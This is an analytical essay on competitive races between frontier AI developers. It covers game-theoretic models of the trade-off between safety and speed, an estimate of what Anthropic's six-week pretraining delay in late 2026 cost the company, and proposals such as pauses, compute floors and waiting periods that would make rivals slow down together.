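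Suppose two developers know that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is 1. The weaker one gets nothing if it loses, so it would give up all its safety to win, which would bring its score to 0.5. The stronger one has to match that score, so it can keep a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of a disaster is 70 percent.

If enmity is one half, the stronger developer can afford a safety level of 0.6. Its score is then 0.2, and the weaker one would have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to match it. Winning that way is worth 0.3 to the weaker developer, but so is losing (half of 0.6), so it has no reason to try. The chance of a disaster falls to 40 percent. In general, the winner's safety level is

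$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

where Δ is its lead in capability, and it can be completely safe once the lead is as large as the enmity. With an enmity of 1, the leader can spend exactly its lead on safety. With less enmity it can spend more, because the follower would rather lose than win with a dangerous system. Enmity falls if the winner shares its gains. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, extend the model to developers that promise to donate part of any enormous profit. If they promised half, to causes they valued as much as their own profits, enmity would halve.

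The next table gives the average chance of disaster when capabilities vary randomly between 0 and 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What developers know | Two developers, enmity 1 | Five developers, enmity 1 | Two developers, enmity ½ | Five developers, enmity ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
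| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More developers make the race more dangerous because the two most capable are usually closer together. When everyone's capability is known, the average gap between them is a third of the capability range with two developers and a sixth with five. The risk also rises when developers know more about their own or their rivals' capability. A developer that doesn't know where it stands chooses a moderate level of safety, but one that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take more risk.

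The results depend on how much safety slows a developer down. If capabilities varied between 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1, full safety would set a developer back by only a tenth of that range, and two developers with an enmity of 1 and full knowledge would have a 10 percent chance of a disaster instead of 67 percent. Current safeguards have been found to cause delays of days or weeks, which suggests that the slowdown is fairly small, but nobody knows how large it would be with full safety.

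### When two developers can watch each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each developer chooses once, but real developers can respond to what a rival does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two developers that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold marks the capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, and it rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the most capable system is at or below the threshold. Above it, the risk of disaster at any moment rises or stays the same as the gap widens. A disaster ends both developers' profits for good. Until then, each developer's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

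Racing adds 1 − *g* to a developer's speed compared with pacing (moving at the speed of the threshold). If both race, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the hazard from racing is lower than that, both prefer to race, and no equilibrium keeps them at the threshold. A developer that paces against a rival that always races gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α, so racing forever stops being an equilibrium only if the hazard is higher than that. If the hazard is between these two values, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both developers would be better off pacing, but which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects of the other.

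Faster safety progress favours pacing because it lowers both cutoffs. Suppose α is 2, β is 1, and the hazard is 0.3 at any distance above the threshold. If safety advances at half the top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the developers race. At nine tenths of the top speed, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. When the threshold moves almost as fast as a developer can, the developer gains little by breaking away from it. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance, a mutual race can remain an equilibrium no matter how close safety progress gets to the top speed. Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety progress as given. If a careful developer's research raised that speed and everyone could use the results, its rival would also find pacing easier to sustain.

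In one of the paper's examples, the leader is slightly ahead and exactly at the safety threshold, and the danger of racing is between the two cutoffs. If the leader races, it earns 0.345 for each unit of its initial profit rate. If it keeps to the threshold and the rival catches up but races on, it earns 0.340. If the rival catches up and then keeps to the threshold too, the same formulas give the leader 0.370. Compared with racing, slowing down therefore lowers the leader's earnings by 1.5 percent if the rival races on and raises them by 7 percent if it doesn't. On these figures, a leader should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17 percent chance that the rival will do the same once level.

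That chance depends on whether each side can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also study developers whose models stay secret until deployment. Two developers can keep to the threshold because each knows that the other will race if it detects a breach. But a developer that starts racing in secret builds a lead before its rival notices, and keeps it after the rival responds. If the danger is moderate, pacing survives only when the secrecy is short. With the same α and β and safety advancing at half speed, the longest secrecy that pacing can survive is 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. The time units are arbitrary, but cutting the hazard by a third cuts the longest secrecy to about a seventh. Developers do keep strong models private for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as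 METR, working inside the companies, could shorten the time before rivals find out.

The two models seem to disagree about information, which raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model but makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's. Their results differ because developers in the older model can respond to what they learn only by cutting safety, while developers in the newer one can hold each other to a pace. Real companies make these decisions repeatedly, so the newer result probably applies better to them. But the newer model has a serious weakness for judging a careless rival. It assumes that the danger depends only on the most capable system, so a developer that trails adds no risk, however careless it is.

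### Three developers and a shared hazard

In Gan's model of the contest for first place, three identical developers each choose a fixed research share and spend 5 percent of their compute on safety. Each developer's system contributes a third of the total hazard, and a catastrophe caused by any of them wipes out what all three stand to gain. The developers also compete for a commercial prize. A month's head start raises a developer's odds of beating a rival by about 8 percent, and a year's multiplies them by 2.5.

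Gan calculates how much a month of delay would have to lower the hazard before a racing developer accepted it:

$$N r + \kappa (N-1)\,\pi$$

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the rate at which they discount later gains (0.25 percent a month), κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds (0.075 per month), and π is the prize's share of the total stakes (one half). The first term is 0.75 percent, three times *r*, because a developer counts the danger its speed poses to its own gains and ignores the equal danger to its two rivals. The second term, 7.5 percent, is the value of better odds of winning the prize. A developer therefore accepts a month's delay only if the delay lowers the hazard by at least about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule that slows all three together, nobody's odds change and the danger to all three is counted, so a reduction of 0.25 percent a month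 is enough.

| | Research share | Months to the end of the path | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Best common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The 69 months should not be taken literally, because the model assumes compute doubles every six months, and chip supply can't grow that fast for nearly six years. At that rate, compute would grow about 2,900-fold over the 69 months, and 0.06 percent of the final stock would be more than all the compute the developer had at the start. The 30-month rule is a better guide to what coordination could achieve, and it still leaves a 47 percent risk.

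Gan also built in the result that the prize drives the race, by setting κ at the value that makes three racing developers put half their compute into research. The calculation does show that discounting and ignoring rivals' losses can't explain such a fast race on their own. Without the prize contest, developers would use 0.33 percent of their compute for research and the risk would be 12 percent. If they still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger its speed causes, they would use 3.1 percent and the risk would be 33 percent. Reaching 50 percent requires both the prize contest and developers ignoring some of the danger they cause.

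### Why extra safety makes developers race faster

If a rule made all three developers spend 25 percent of their compute on safety instead of 5 percent, safety learning would speed up by only 62 percent because of diminishing returns. Under Gan's equations, the risk would fall from 75 percent to about 46 percent if the developers kept half their compute for research.

But in the model, the developers respond to the lower hazard by speeding up. Once safety research has removed much of the hazard, another month of delay reduces risk by less than before, while the prize is as attractive as ever. The developers raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, the most they can after safety takes its 25, and finish about two months earlier. The risk falls only to 53.6 percent, because the faster racing cancels about a quarter of the safety gain. A common rule on speed, together with the same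 25 percent safety share, would lower the risk to 4.1 percent.

Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but they did not agree to limit their speed. In the model, audits can lower the risk by increasing safety work, but they don't slow any company down.

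The offset is probably too large because sales don't count in the model. The developers put 75 percent of their compute into research and 25 percent into safety, which leaves none for customers. A real company couldn't stop serving its customers. If it had to keep 45 percent of its compute for them, a 25 percent safety share would leave only 30 percent for research, and the rule would slow it down. The response to a safety requirement therefore depends on whether the compute for safety comes from customers or from research.

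### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan then holds one developer to a low research share and lets the other two respond. The last column, calculated from his formulas, shows how much the restrained developer gives up.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three followed the rule | Restrained developer's chance of the prize |
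|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

A developer that almost stops its research cuts the risk by 18 percentage points, and most of that reduction comes from its own systems. If its rivals had carried on at 50 percent, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent. The rivals' slowdown accounts for only four of those points, and to bring it about the developer gives up nearly all chance of winning the prize.

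Gan finds that when one of *N* developers makes a small cut, its rivals slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer is worth without it. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. With two developers the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, and with four it is 8. Gan's baseline has three developers and a prize exactly at the threshold, so a small cut has no effect on the rivals.

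Modest restraint also has little effect on a developer's chance of winning the prize. Cutting its research share from 50 to 45 percent delays its arrival by 0.6 months, which lowers that chance from 33 to about 32 percent. Extra safety work that uses compute taken from customers doesn't change the arrival date, so it doesn't change anyone's odds of winning. Rivals in the model respond only to changes in their odds, so they don't respond to this work. If one developer raised its safety share to 25 percent in this way and the others did nothing, the risk would fall from 75 to about 68 percent. Cutting its research share to 10 percent would reduce the risk by the same amount, but the developer would lose the prize.

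Even a developer whose own systems were perfectly safe would still face a 60 percent chance of catastrophe from the other two.

### When the careful developer shares the disaster

In all these models, a disaster hurts the careful developer as much as the careless one. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, a disaster strikes only the developer that cut corners, and that developer loses everything it has earned so far. A careful developer can therefore wait for its rival to fail. OpenAI's training halts in 2026 were partly a private loss of this kind, though Hugging Face was also harmed.

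Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a worse shared disaster need not make developers more careful. Suppose two developers could each deploy a system that is safe with 80 percent probability. Deploying costs 10, a disaster costs each of them 1,000, and a safe system is worth *V* to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other. The first to deploy expects 0.8*V* − 200 − 10. The other expects −200, because it suffers the disaster too. The expected disaster loss is the same whether a developer goes first or its rival does, so each prefers to go first whenever *V* is above 12.5. But the expected payoff from deploying first is positive only if *V* is above 262.5.

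If *V* is 100, going first has an expected value of −130, but the developer still does it because following is worth −200. Doubling the cost of a disaster to 2,000 raises the *V* at which going first breaks even to 512.5, while the *V* above which going first beats following stays at 12.5. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of *V* in which developers deploy at an expected loss.

Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion, since more danger makes pacing easier in their model. The two models differ in what happens when a developer holds back. Tan assumes that its rival will deploy a system with the same chance of disaster anyway, so holding back protects nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses removes danger at least until the follower catches up, and the follower may then pause too. Tan's reasoning applies best to the last weeks of a race between rivals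 that are almost ready. Holding back has some benefit if a developer is months ahead or its rival might agree to stop.

### What people do in an experimental race

None of these models has been checked against real AI companies, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people played a simple race. In each round, each player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

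Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent risk groups, though they had expected players to be more careful when the risk was higher. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. They chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so, and they tended to choose it more when they were behind and less when they were ahead.

This suggests that a leader's restraint may reassure a follower, and that a careful developer that falls behind will feel pressure to cut corners. The evidence is limited, though. The 338 participants played for small stakes compared with a company's. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for effects of the opponent's behaviour only after their planned tests had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment with those effects as the main hypothesis. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk,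 and players who ignored a large risk to themselves would have even less reason to worry about one they shared.

### How far to trust the predictions

Most of the numbers in Gan's model are judgements, including the 75 percent risk and the 18 months. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, three racing developers still do much worse than they would under a common rule, which would bring the risk to 3.8 percent. But a racing developer would then accept a month of delay if it lowered the hazard by only 1.7 percent, and a careful developer with perfectly safe systems would face a 17 percent risk from its rivals instead of 60 percent.

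The model stops working if the risk is much lower, below about 12 percent, because then no strength of competition makes developers settle on a 50 percent research share. At a risk of 10 percent, a month of delay is worth so little that they would race faster than that even without a prize. Someone who accepts the survey medians of 5 to 10 percent therefore can't use Gan's estimate of how much competition matters. The model also fails if the path takes less than about 13 months. Gan's results are more reliable about direction than about size. In his model, one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, and a stronger contest for the prize makes the race faster.

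The assumption that developers are identical is a bigger problem, because the question is about a careful developer and a careless one. Gan's equations can be adapted to estimate roughly how much the difference matters. If one of the three developers stops its safety research and uses the compute to serve customers, the chance of a catastrophe rises from 75 to 84 percent. If another developer responds by raising its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance falls only to about 79 percent, because that developer's research protects only its own systems. The careful developer could reduce the risk further by publishing its results, if the careless one used them.

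Real companies also differ in size and position. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a large gap can choose to be safe, while two equal competitors push each other towards no safety at all. A careful developer that leads by months is therefore in a much better position than one in a close race, but the American companies' leads over one another look small.

The models include governments only as a possible source of a rule, but governments could also make the race worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was to fall behind a rival country. The Trump administration already argues against regulation by saying that the US could lose its lead. A government that rewards the winner with contracts and protection raises the value of finishing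 first, and Gan's results are very sensitive to that value. If a head start mattered half as much, the three developers would put 8 percent of their compute into research and the risk would be 49 percent. If it mattered twice as much, they would put in 95 percent and the risk would be 81 percent.

Finally, these models assume that developers agree about the danger, which real developers do not. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer that believes the hazard is below the lower cutoff will race even if its rival believes the hazard is far above the upper cutoff. Openness about capabilities would not solve this, because the two would still disagree about how dangerous those capabilities are.

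Differences in trust can be just as harmful. In the earlier example from Tan, suppose a developer believes that its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent. It now expects to lose 300 if it follows and 210 if it goes first with a system worth nothing, so it would deploy even a worthless system to keep the rival from deploying one it considers more dangerous. Tan calls this extra motive a saviour premium, and it grows with the harm a disaster would do. If the developer is right about the two systems, going first does lower the risk. But the rival may also believe that its own system is the safer one, and then both race harder the more they fear a disaster. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each justified building advanced AI partly by the danger of leaving it to someone else.

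## A worked judgement on Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks. This is a good decision to try the six steps on, because Anthropic gave some dates and staff numbers. It also came nine months after the company loosened its own rule about when to stop.

### The promise Anthropic dropped in February

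That rule was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for models that could do serious harm. Under the older versions, a model that gave people with basic technical knowledge significant help in making biological weapons needed extra safeguards. If Anthropic could not put them in place at once, it had to weaken the model or postpone its release, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). In February 2025 the safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might be such a model. Anthropic tested it for almost a week, decided it was less capable than feared, and released it slightly late.

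Version 3.0 of the policy took effect in February 2026 and dropped the general promise to pause when safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic now promises to hold back only if it has a significant lead, and only until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe or no longer has that lead. It reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, developers with weaker protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Some defenders of voluntary policies add that these policies are useful even when their promises are not absolute, because governments find it easier to require a safeguard that several companies already use.

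Critics replied that a company can collect a lot of information about a danger and still train the next model. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Zvi Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would find that out. The new promise is also hard to enforce because public scores don't reliably show which American developer is ahead, so outsiders can't tell when Anthropic has a significant lead.

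### What Anthropic decided in November

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first large stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of the essay in which Amodei says that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

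The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in the preceding months. They come from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that they include several of the most senior capability leads.

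Two other measures affect how Anthropic uses finished models. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety work can go ahead. Three weeks after customers received Claude Fable 5.2, it also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. Scripps News quotes Amodei as saying that holding models back has led to "costly delays". The pause reduces Anthropic's sales but doesn't take up research time, so the estimates below leave it out.

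### The compute and staff that moved

Anthropic has not said how much compute the delay frees or where it went, but the numbers given earlier allow a rough estimate. Anthropic was spending about $18 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, at least two thirds of it on work other than serving customers. If a tenth of that research compute goes to final training runs, as one estimate for OpenAI suggests, six weeks of compute for those runs is worth about $140 million, or a little under 1 percent of the year's bill. Moving all of it to safety would raise the safety share from about 5 to about 12 percent for those six weeks.

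But Anthropic may not have moved the computing power to safety work. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on their later training anyway. In that case, Anthropic used its chips as it would have without the delay.

The staff numbers are clearer. Moving 150 people to safety work would involve about 3 percent of Anthropic's employees, but it would more than double the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted there. Even if Anthropic had twice that many, the move would increase its safety staff by more than half.

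The loss to capability research depends on the size of the teams the 150 people left, which Anthropic has not published. If people account for a third of research costs and partly repeat each other's work, as assumed earlier, 1 percent fewer researchers would slow research by about a quarter of a percent. Losing 150 people from teams totalling 1,000 would slow it by about 4 percent, or 15 days over a year. The loss would be 7 days if the teams totalled 2,000 and 32 days if they totalled 500. These figures are based on all researchers contributing equally, so they are too low if the senior leads contributed more than most.

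### From six weeks to months of delay

"At least six weeks, from November to January" could describe a much longer delay. A run moved from 1 November to 31 January would start 13 weeks late, even without an extension.

According to Rojas, Amodei writes in a footnote that smaller-scale research continues and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. The low estimate below is based on recovering a third of the delay, the middle one a fifth and the high one a tenth.

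Growing compute can also help. If Anthropic's compute doubles every six months, it has 17 percent more after six weeks, and a run that would have taken three months takes 13 days less. With a nine-month doubling time, the run takes 9 days less. If the new chips arrive at the wrong time or in the wrong place, the run is no shorter.

The 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers still have the previous model. According to Tech Trenches, METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If four new models in a year produced the whole speedup, then at the middle value each would make research 19 percent faster, and using the older model for 14 days would lose about two days. Four such waits would lose 9 days a year, or 4 and 13 days at the ends of METR's range. These figures are probably somewhat too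 high, since METR attributes only about 80 percent of the speedup to AI, and Anthropic would have spent part of the 14 days testing the model anyway.

| Days of delay by the end of 2027 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later start of pretraining | 42 | 42 | 91 |
| Won back by running on more chips | −13 | −9 | 0 |
| Won back by smaller-scale research | −14 | −8 | −9 |
| Fewer capability researchers for a year | 7 | 15 | 32 |
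| 14-day wait, four times | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| **Total** | **26 (0.9 months)** | **49 (1.6 months)** | **127 (4.2 months)** |

The high total is nearly five times the low one, mainly because of the start date. Moving that date from 42 to 91 days late, with the rest of the middle column unchanged, raises the total from 49 to 78 days. Changing only one of the other inputs gives a range of 41 to 66 days for team size, 39 to 62 for what Anthropic recovers, and 44 to 53 for the loss from the wait.

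Gan's arrival formula gives a similar answer for the pretraining part. A developer that stopped all capability research for six weeks would finish an 18-month path 15 days late if it stopped at the start, and 35 days late if it stopped in month 15. The middle column has 25 days. Anthropic did not stop all its research, so the formula should overstate its loss. But the formula leaves out the risk of missing a turn to use a large data centre.

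### The delay against the lead

A three-month lead over the closest American rival would shrink to 2.1 months in the low case and 1.4 in the middle one. In the high case, Anthropic would end up 1.2 months behind. A seven-month lead over Chinese developers would shrink to 6.1, 5.4 and 2.8 months in the same three cases. Anthropic could therefore accept the delay and still be ahead of Chinese developers in all of them.

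The American comparison is much less certain, because Anthropic may not have had three months to spare. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and says the latest, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on a coding index, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a piece hostile to Amodei's proposals. Freedom Bunker also mentions reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more capable than any they sell. If that is true, rankings of released models are weak evidence of who is ahead inside the laboratories.

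The effect of Anthropic's delay also depends on how long its rivals were delayed. OpenAI lost 20 to 50 days to its training halts in 2026, which is close to the middle estimate for Anthropic, so Anthropic's delay may have done little more than restore the gap that existed between the two companies before the summer. Google has announced no comparable halt, so it gains the full length of Anthropic's delay.

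Whether Anthropic can delay without falling behind depends more on its lead than on anything in the table. Cutting the assumed lead from three months to one would put Anthropic behind in the middle case. No plausible change to how far the 14-day wait sets Anthropic back matters nearly as much.

### What the time could buy

Anthropic says security is one of the two main purposes of the delay. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive weights, replaced some outside software with its own, and reviewed training data to improve alignment, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret, since an issue can be anything from an outdated program to a flaw that gives attackers access to the weights, and Anthropic began much of this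 work before the delay.

The earlier theft example shows how much the security work has to achieve. A seven-month lead with a 30 percent chance of being lost entirely to theft averages 4.9 months. A delay of 1.6 months leaves 5.4 months, so the security work has to cut the chance of theft to about 9 percent to keep the same average. In the low case, cutting it to 20 percent is enough. In the high case, only 2.8 months are left, and even perfect security could not make up for the delay. The 30 percent is invented, and a lower chance of theft would weaken the case for the delay.

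Gan's baseline implies that six more weeks of alignment research would cut the later hazard from Anthropic's own models by about 11 percent. If three developers are equally dangerous and the total risk is 75 percent, that cut lowers the total to just under 74 percent. If both rivals also used what Anthropic learned, the total would fall to about 71 percent. These gains are small, and they rest on the same guess about productivity as the rest of Gan's model.

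Anthropic's record on its own goals gives a more concrete idea of what it can do in six weeks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as everyone in its bug bounty scheme combined. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by 1 January 2027, but by its own assessment it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The work took about seven and a half months, so six weeks would have covered less than a fifth of it.

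Six weeks is therefore enough to finish projects already well under way, such as moving weights to a safer cluster, but probably not enough to solve a new research problem. The staff moves may matter more in the long run, because Rojas reports that the people who moved earlier did so indefinitely. The delay would also make up for the lost time if it prevented a single halt as long as OpenAI's, although nobody could confirm that it had.

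### What rivals have done so far

Gan's model predicts that rivals will hardly speed up or slow down in response to a delay of 1.6 or 4.2 months, because neither changes their prospects enough. With three equal developers, the shorter delay lowers the slower one's chance of the prize from 33 to about 31 percent, and the longer delay lowers it to about 27 percent.

The first reactions mostly fit that prediction. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest gains, as Constantin notes. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and one index puts it 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Freedom Bunker. Mark Zuckerberg had answered Amodei's September essay by saying that laboratories should police themselves.

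OpenAI came closest to a positive response. On the same day as Amodei's essay, it published a post saying that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other frontier developers to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches points out that the post contains no threshold, timeline or means of enforcement. The post also came out too soon to be a considered reply to the essay.

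A rival that wanted to match the delay would have trouble confirming that it happened. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day that pretraining starts. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of secrecy undermines pacing. The outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit could publicly confirm the start date, which would reveal little about the AI model.

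### Caution or protecting a market position

Some people accept Amodei's explanation. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, sees the staff moves as a real sacrifice and thinks the decision fits Anthropic's long-standing aims. Suppose the future has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first and 60 percent if anyone else does. Stopping alone is then a bad choice for Anthropic, but it makes sense to ask everyone to slow down while slowing down a little itself. The reasoning resembles Tan's saviour premium, and it holds only if Anthropic is the safer developer.

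Others see a company protecting its position. A critic quoted by Freedom Bunker says that Anthropic missed its schedule by six weeks and then presented the slip as restraint, while asking for a law that would make competitors wait. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successors, which Freedom Bunker notes is a large part of any American developer's lead. In October 2025, before the delay, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, had already accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it used fear to get rules that favour it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the accusation a convenient line and judged that Anthropic's leaders were sincere.

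The timing fits both readings. Anthropic had already stated in its share prospectus of 26 October that it chose to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. So Amodei did not invent the delay for his essay, and a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. But a company that had simply fallen behind schedule could also have had reason to give that explanation in October. The share price doesn't settle the question either. It rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, according to the Associated Press, but funds that track MSCI's global indexes had to buy the stock that day.

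The staff moves are better evidence of caution than the dates, because a company that had only missed a deadline would want its senior capability researchers to stay on capability work and catch up. The moves don't rule out a commercial motive. Better security and alignment also help Anthropic sell its models, and a sincere company can still benefit from the rules it asks for. The motive matters for the forecast mainly because a company that cares about the outcome of the work is more likely to extend the delay in January if the work is unfinished, which would push the cost towards the high estimate.

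### What 2027 could show

The date pretraining starts will be the earliest useful evidence. A start in the first half of January would support the low or middle estimate. If Anthropic had planned to begin on 1 November, a start in February or later would mean a slip of more than 13 weeks, and the high estimate would be too low.

The next model's benchmark scores will be less informative than they look. On Epoch AI's index, the middle estimate of the delay's effect is a point or two and the high estimate is about four, which the uncertainty in the scores could easily hide. A better test is to compare Anthropic's lead or lag against its closest American rival on demanding tasks, such as long coding jobs, before the delay and when the new model comes out.

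If that gap has worsened by less than two months and customers have stayed, Anthropic was able to delay and still keep up. If a rival's model has stayed clearly ahead for more than three months and Anthropic has lost large customers to it, the delay may have put Anthropic behind, though Google was already gaining in November and might have pulled ahead anyway. To tell whether the delay was responsible, analysts would need to know whether Anthropic's model was late or merely weaker than expected.

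Anthropic's own conduct would be harder to dismiss as evidence. If it moves the researchers back to capability work before the summer, drops the 14-day wait, or starts the following model without any similar check, its managers will have decided that they can't keep up these safety measures and still compete. If it lengthens the wait while still winning customers, they will have decided that they can do both.

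## What to do when one developer cannot afford the cost alone

A leading developer can probably absorb a delay of six weeks, but a year's delay would erase any American company's lead over the others. In Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone also removes far less risk than a rule that slows everyone. Cheaper safeguards help, but not enough to make up for a year's delay. The alternative is to make rivals slow down too.

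Six proposals from 2026 would do this. The AI Futures Project made the first four in the table, Dario Amodei proposed the waiting period, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the shared limit. The last column lists what an outsider has to check, and its first four entries come from Gan.

| Rule | Example | What an auditor has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves customers | That no chips train or improve models |
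| Compute floors | At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the developer classifies each job, and the published research |
| Lag on research models | AI research uses only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Which models do AI research |
| Risk cap | At most 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, which assessors have to estimate |
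| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successors | When training ended, and which models do AI research |
| Shared capability limit | No figure yet | Each developer's score on comparable text, and proof that it has met a safety milestone |

Most of these rules need government backing. The AI Futures Project thinks the US could order a pause today with almost no preparation. A commenter on the project's blog doubted this, because no existing statute mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps. The government would have to stretch an emergency law, and the Supreme Court has ruled 6 to 3 that one candidate, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, does not even authorise peacetime tariffs.

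A law would penalize American companies that refused to comply but not Chinese ones, though Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy.

### Pausing, or dividing compute by law

A pause is the easiest rule to write. The government would require developers to use their compute only to serve customers and to leave the rest idle. Auditors would not have to tell safety research from capability research, since chips could not be used for either. But companies could use their running models to produce training data for later, and engineers would keep finding ways to run models with less compute. The AI Futures Project regards a pause as a stopgap until a better rule is ready.

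Compute floors, which set minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, let some research continue. With floors of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, capability research would get at most 5 percent. Developers would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, apart from approved exceptions. This would remove most of the reason to pass off capability research as safety research, so auditors would not need to judge the purpose of every project. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety floor of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capability research, and raise it once the publication rules worked.

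Safety research also produces some capability gains. The AI Futures Project assumes that these would equal another 5 percent of compute, for a total of 10 percent. By Gan's arrival formula, cutting the research share from 50 to 10 percent delays a developer by 10 months on an 18-month path. Without the extra gains, the share would be 5 percent and the delay 15 months. If China would need about a year to catch up with a country that stopped, the delay from the floors would use up most or all of that time.

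Most of the delay would also come too early. In Gan's equations, a developer with a 10 percent share reaches the middle of the capability scale 9.4 months late and the end 10.2 months late. The second half of the scale, where the danger is greatest, would take 3.7 months instead of 2.9. The AI Futures Project makes the same criticism of its own proposal. A fixed share slows research from the first day, when models are weakest, and growing compute and better models then make up for the smaller share.

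Developers could cheat on floors too. A developer could sell access to a partner that generates training data and sends it back, and count the chips as serving customers. It could also train on records of what its customers did. The AI Futures Project would ban both and enforce the bans with auditors inside the companies, interviews with whistleblowers and harsh penalties.

Its team wants strict pacing to begin roughly when AI can do all software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start earlier, but all favour a moderate trial now, such as a safety floor of 5 to 20 percent.

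### Keeping the newest model out of research

Another approach is to limit the AI that helps with the research. Amodei's proposed waiting period would give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker. A qualified agency could extend it.

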